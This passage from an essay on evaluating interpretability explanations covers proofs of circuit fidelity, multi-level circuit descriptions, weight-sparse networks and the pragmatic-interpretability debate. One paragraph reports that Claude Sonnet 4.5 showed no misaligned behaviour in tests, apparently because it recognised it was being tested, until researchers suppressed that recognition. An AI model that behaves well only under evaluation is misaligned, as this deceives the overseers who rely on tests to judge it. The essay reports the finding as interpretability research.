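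Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed close to nothing for about half of the networks. On inspection, many of these networks turned out not to follow the explanation, so the weak guarantees had revealed a real mismatch. But a weak guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the problem may be how someone turned it into a proof, as the cruder method in the table shows. These proofs also cover only a network's correct answers, so explaining its mistakes would not raise the guarantee.

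Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of its network's output for every possible image in a small region around a test image, rather than measuring the circuit's accuracy. Circuits they found by testing samples kept this agreement in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always kept it and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components instead of 16.5 on one dataset. Finding each one took almost 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, even though the image networks were small.

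Scaling up is the main obstacle for all such proofs. Small errors in each part of a network mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume they add up in the worst possible way unless someone can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to derive a proof automatically from a trained crosscoder, which would save researchers from writing one by hand for every network. The guarantee is meaningful for single MLP layers but still worthless for a whole language model.

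### Linking each statement to the computation beneath it

Ghidra displays decompiled code next to the machine instructions, so an analyst has both a readable version and an exact one. Selecting a line in one highlights the matching part of the other. The analyst reads the decompiled version and checks the instructions when something looks odd.

Explanations of networks could work the same way. The closest example is the circuit Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found for closing strings in Python, which can be described at three levels.

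| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model closes a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. |
| Steps | One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head attends to the mark and copies its type to the output. |
| Computation | Twelve nodes joined by nine connections, each with its weight |

Someone who doubts the word "detects" can look up the neuron and see which tokens activate it. The lowest level also shows how much the other two leave out. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them.

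An evaluator should score each level separately, because many people will read only the top one. In this example the top sentence, like the rule for indirect objects, reproduces none of the model's mistakes, no matter how faithful the twelve nodes are. Each link also needs its own evidence, such as the prompts used to test the label. A link helps only if people follow it, and the readers misled by DIRTY's swapped labels mostly didn't check the labels against the code.

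For larger networks, even the lowest level may not be exact, as the error nodes in attribution graphs show. The upper levels are also hard to build. An essay on the interpretability research website Transformer Circuits Thread describes larger patterns that researchers found by understanding the small parts, including patterns that recur within a network. Most of its examples come from image networks, because language models pack many features into the same neurons, which hides this kind of structure.

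### Networks trained to be easier to explain

If a network's computation is too tangled for a short, faithful explanation, researchers can train a less tangled network. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They measured the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

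A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They don't expect the method ever to produce a state-of-the-art model. Small circuits can also still be hard to interpret. The researchers chose three that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

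Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further to use as few attention links between tokens as possible, while keeping their predictions close to a target level of accuracy. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its possible links and the larger OLMo-7B 0.44 per cent. They describe the original performance as preserved, but the targets were slightly worse than the original models' scores, with perplexity about 2 per cent higher for GPT-2 and 4 per cent higher for OLMo. On one copying prompt, nine attention heads were enough to account for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right token, compared with 61 in the original.

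But those nine heads explain the new network, while the original GPT-2 still spreads the same work over many more. Draye and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original's predictions, which helps keep the outputs similar but not necessarily the steps that produce them. Before using the sparse network to explain the original, an evaluator would have to test it like any other explanation.

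Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These results suggest that the two kinds of model have something in common, but two interventions and one shared weakness are not enough to show that they work the same way.

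The problem disappears if people use the sparse network itself. For a narrow task where mistakes are costly, a somewhat weaker network with a faithful explanation may well be worth having.

### What are explanations for?

These choices reflect a disagreement about the purpose of interpretability. Researchers who work on proofs put fidelity first. Wu and colleagues hold that any rigorous understanding of a network should lead to a guarantee about its performance, and Hadad and colleagues call guarantees essential because people want to use circuits for safety. Their position is supported by the fact that a clear but false explanation is dangerous. But fidelity can't be the only aim, since a copy of the network is perfectly faithful and explains nothing.

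The "pragmatic" view starts from what people can do with an explanation. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on completely reverse engineering networks. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying research to objective tasks that have some connection with safety. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting one direction from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction from a single pair of prompts and understood very little of what else was going on.

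The same essay directly challenges scorecards like the one above. The team spent much of 2024 improving the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders. In retrospect, it thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew what a given error meant in practice. It learned more from trying the autoencoders on real tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

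This is a strong reason not to pursue a better position on the frontier for its own sake, but a weaker reason to drop measures of fidelity. The Claude example shows that a method can work without much understanding, so success at a task doesn't show that an explanation is true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the habit of judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream measure. Google DeepMind itself acknowledges the danger. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases and miss real deception. The team also accepts tests of understanding as tasks, including finding a hidden goal or predicting the effect of an intervention, and this kind of scorecard records the same tests.

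Other researchers still aim for full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the sparse models, argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to circuits that are becoming both simpler and more faithful. With a complete account, researchers could also answer questions that nobody has thought to ask yet, which they can't do with a tool built for one task. The sparse models are the best evidence that full understanding is possible, though the compute they need suggests it is far off. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

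The two camps disagree mostly about where researchers should spend their time. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't ask anyone to stop pursuing it. The pragmatic view is right that an explanation's intended use should set the fidelity threshold. But evaluators have to check the explanation against the network to tell whether it meets that threshold, because its usefulness doesn't show that it does.

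### Matching the scores to the use

| Use | What should decide | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a known failure | Error agreement on inputs like the one that failed, and how quickly people find the cause | Coverage of other behaviour |
| Auditing a network before people rely on it | The worst score on any kind of input, the share of the network left unexplained, and whether readers become overconfident | Length |
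| Editing a network | Whether the explanation predicts the effects of interventions, including side effects on other tasks | Plain language |
| Making a scientific claim | Mechanistic fidelity compared with rival explanations, and whether the result holds in other networks | Speed of reading |

An explanation used for debugging can be narrow. Someone who wants to know why a model closes long lists wrongly needs little more than the fact about averaging, and can check it by shortening the list. Mistakes in the explanation also do little harm, because a fix based on a wrong cause usually fails straight away.

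In an audit, by contrast, nobody knows in advance which input matters, so high average fidelity is little reassurance. Proofs would be most useful here, but the networks are usually much too large for them. Until that changes, an auditor has to rely on sampled tests and state which parts of the network nobody has explained.

Editing a network and making scientific claims both depend on the internal steps. An explanation used for editing only has to work on one network, but a claim about how transformers copy text has to hold in more than one.

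In the invented scorecard, the labelled circuit would be the best choice for an edit because it predicts the most swaps correctly. Someone debugging the network's mistakes might prefer the long program, which reproduces 88 per cent of them, although it takes longer to read. For an audit, even the long program fails to reproduce about one mistake in eight, so the auditor may be right to reject all three explanations.
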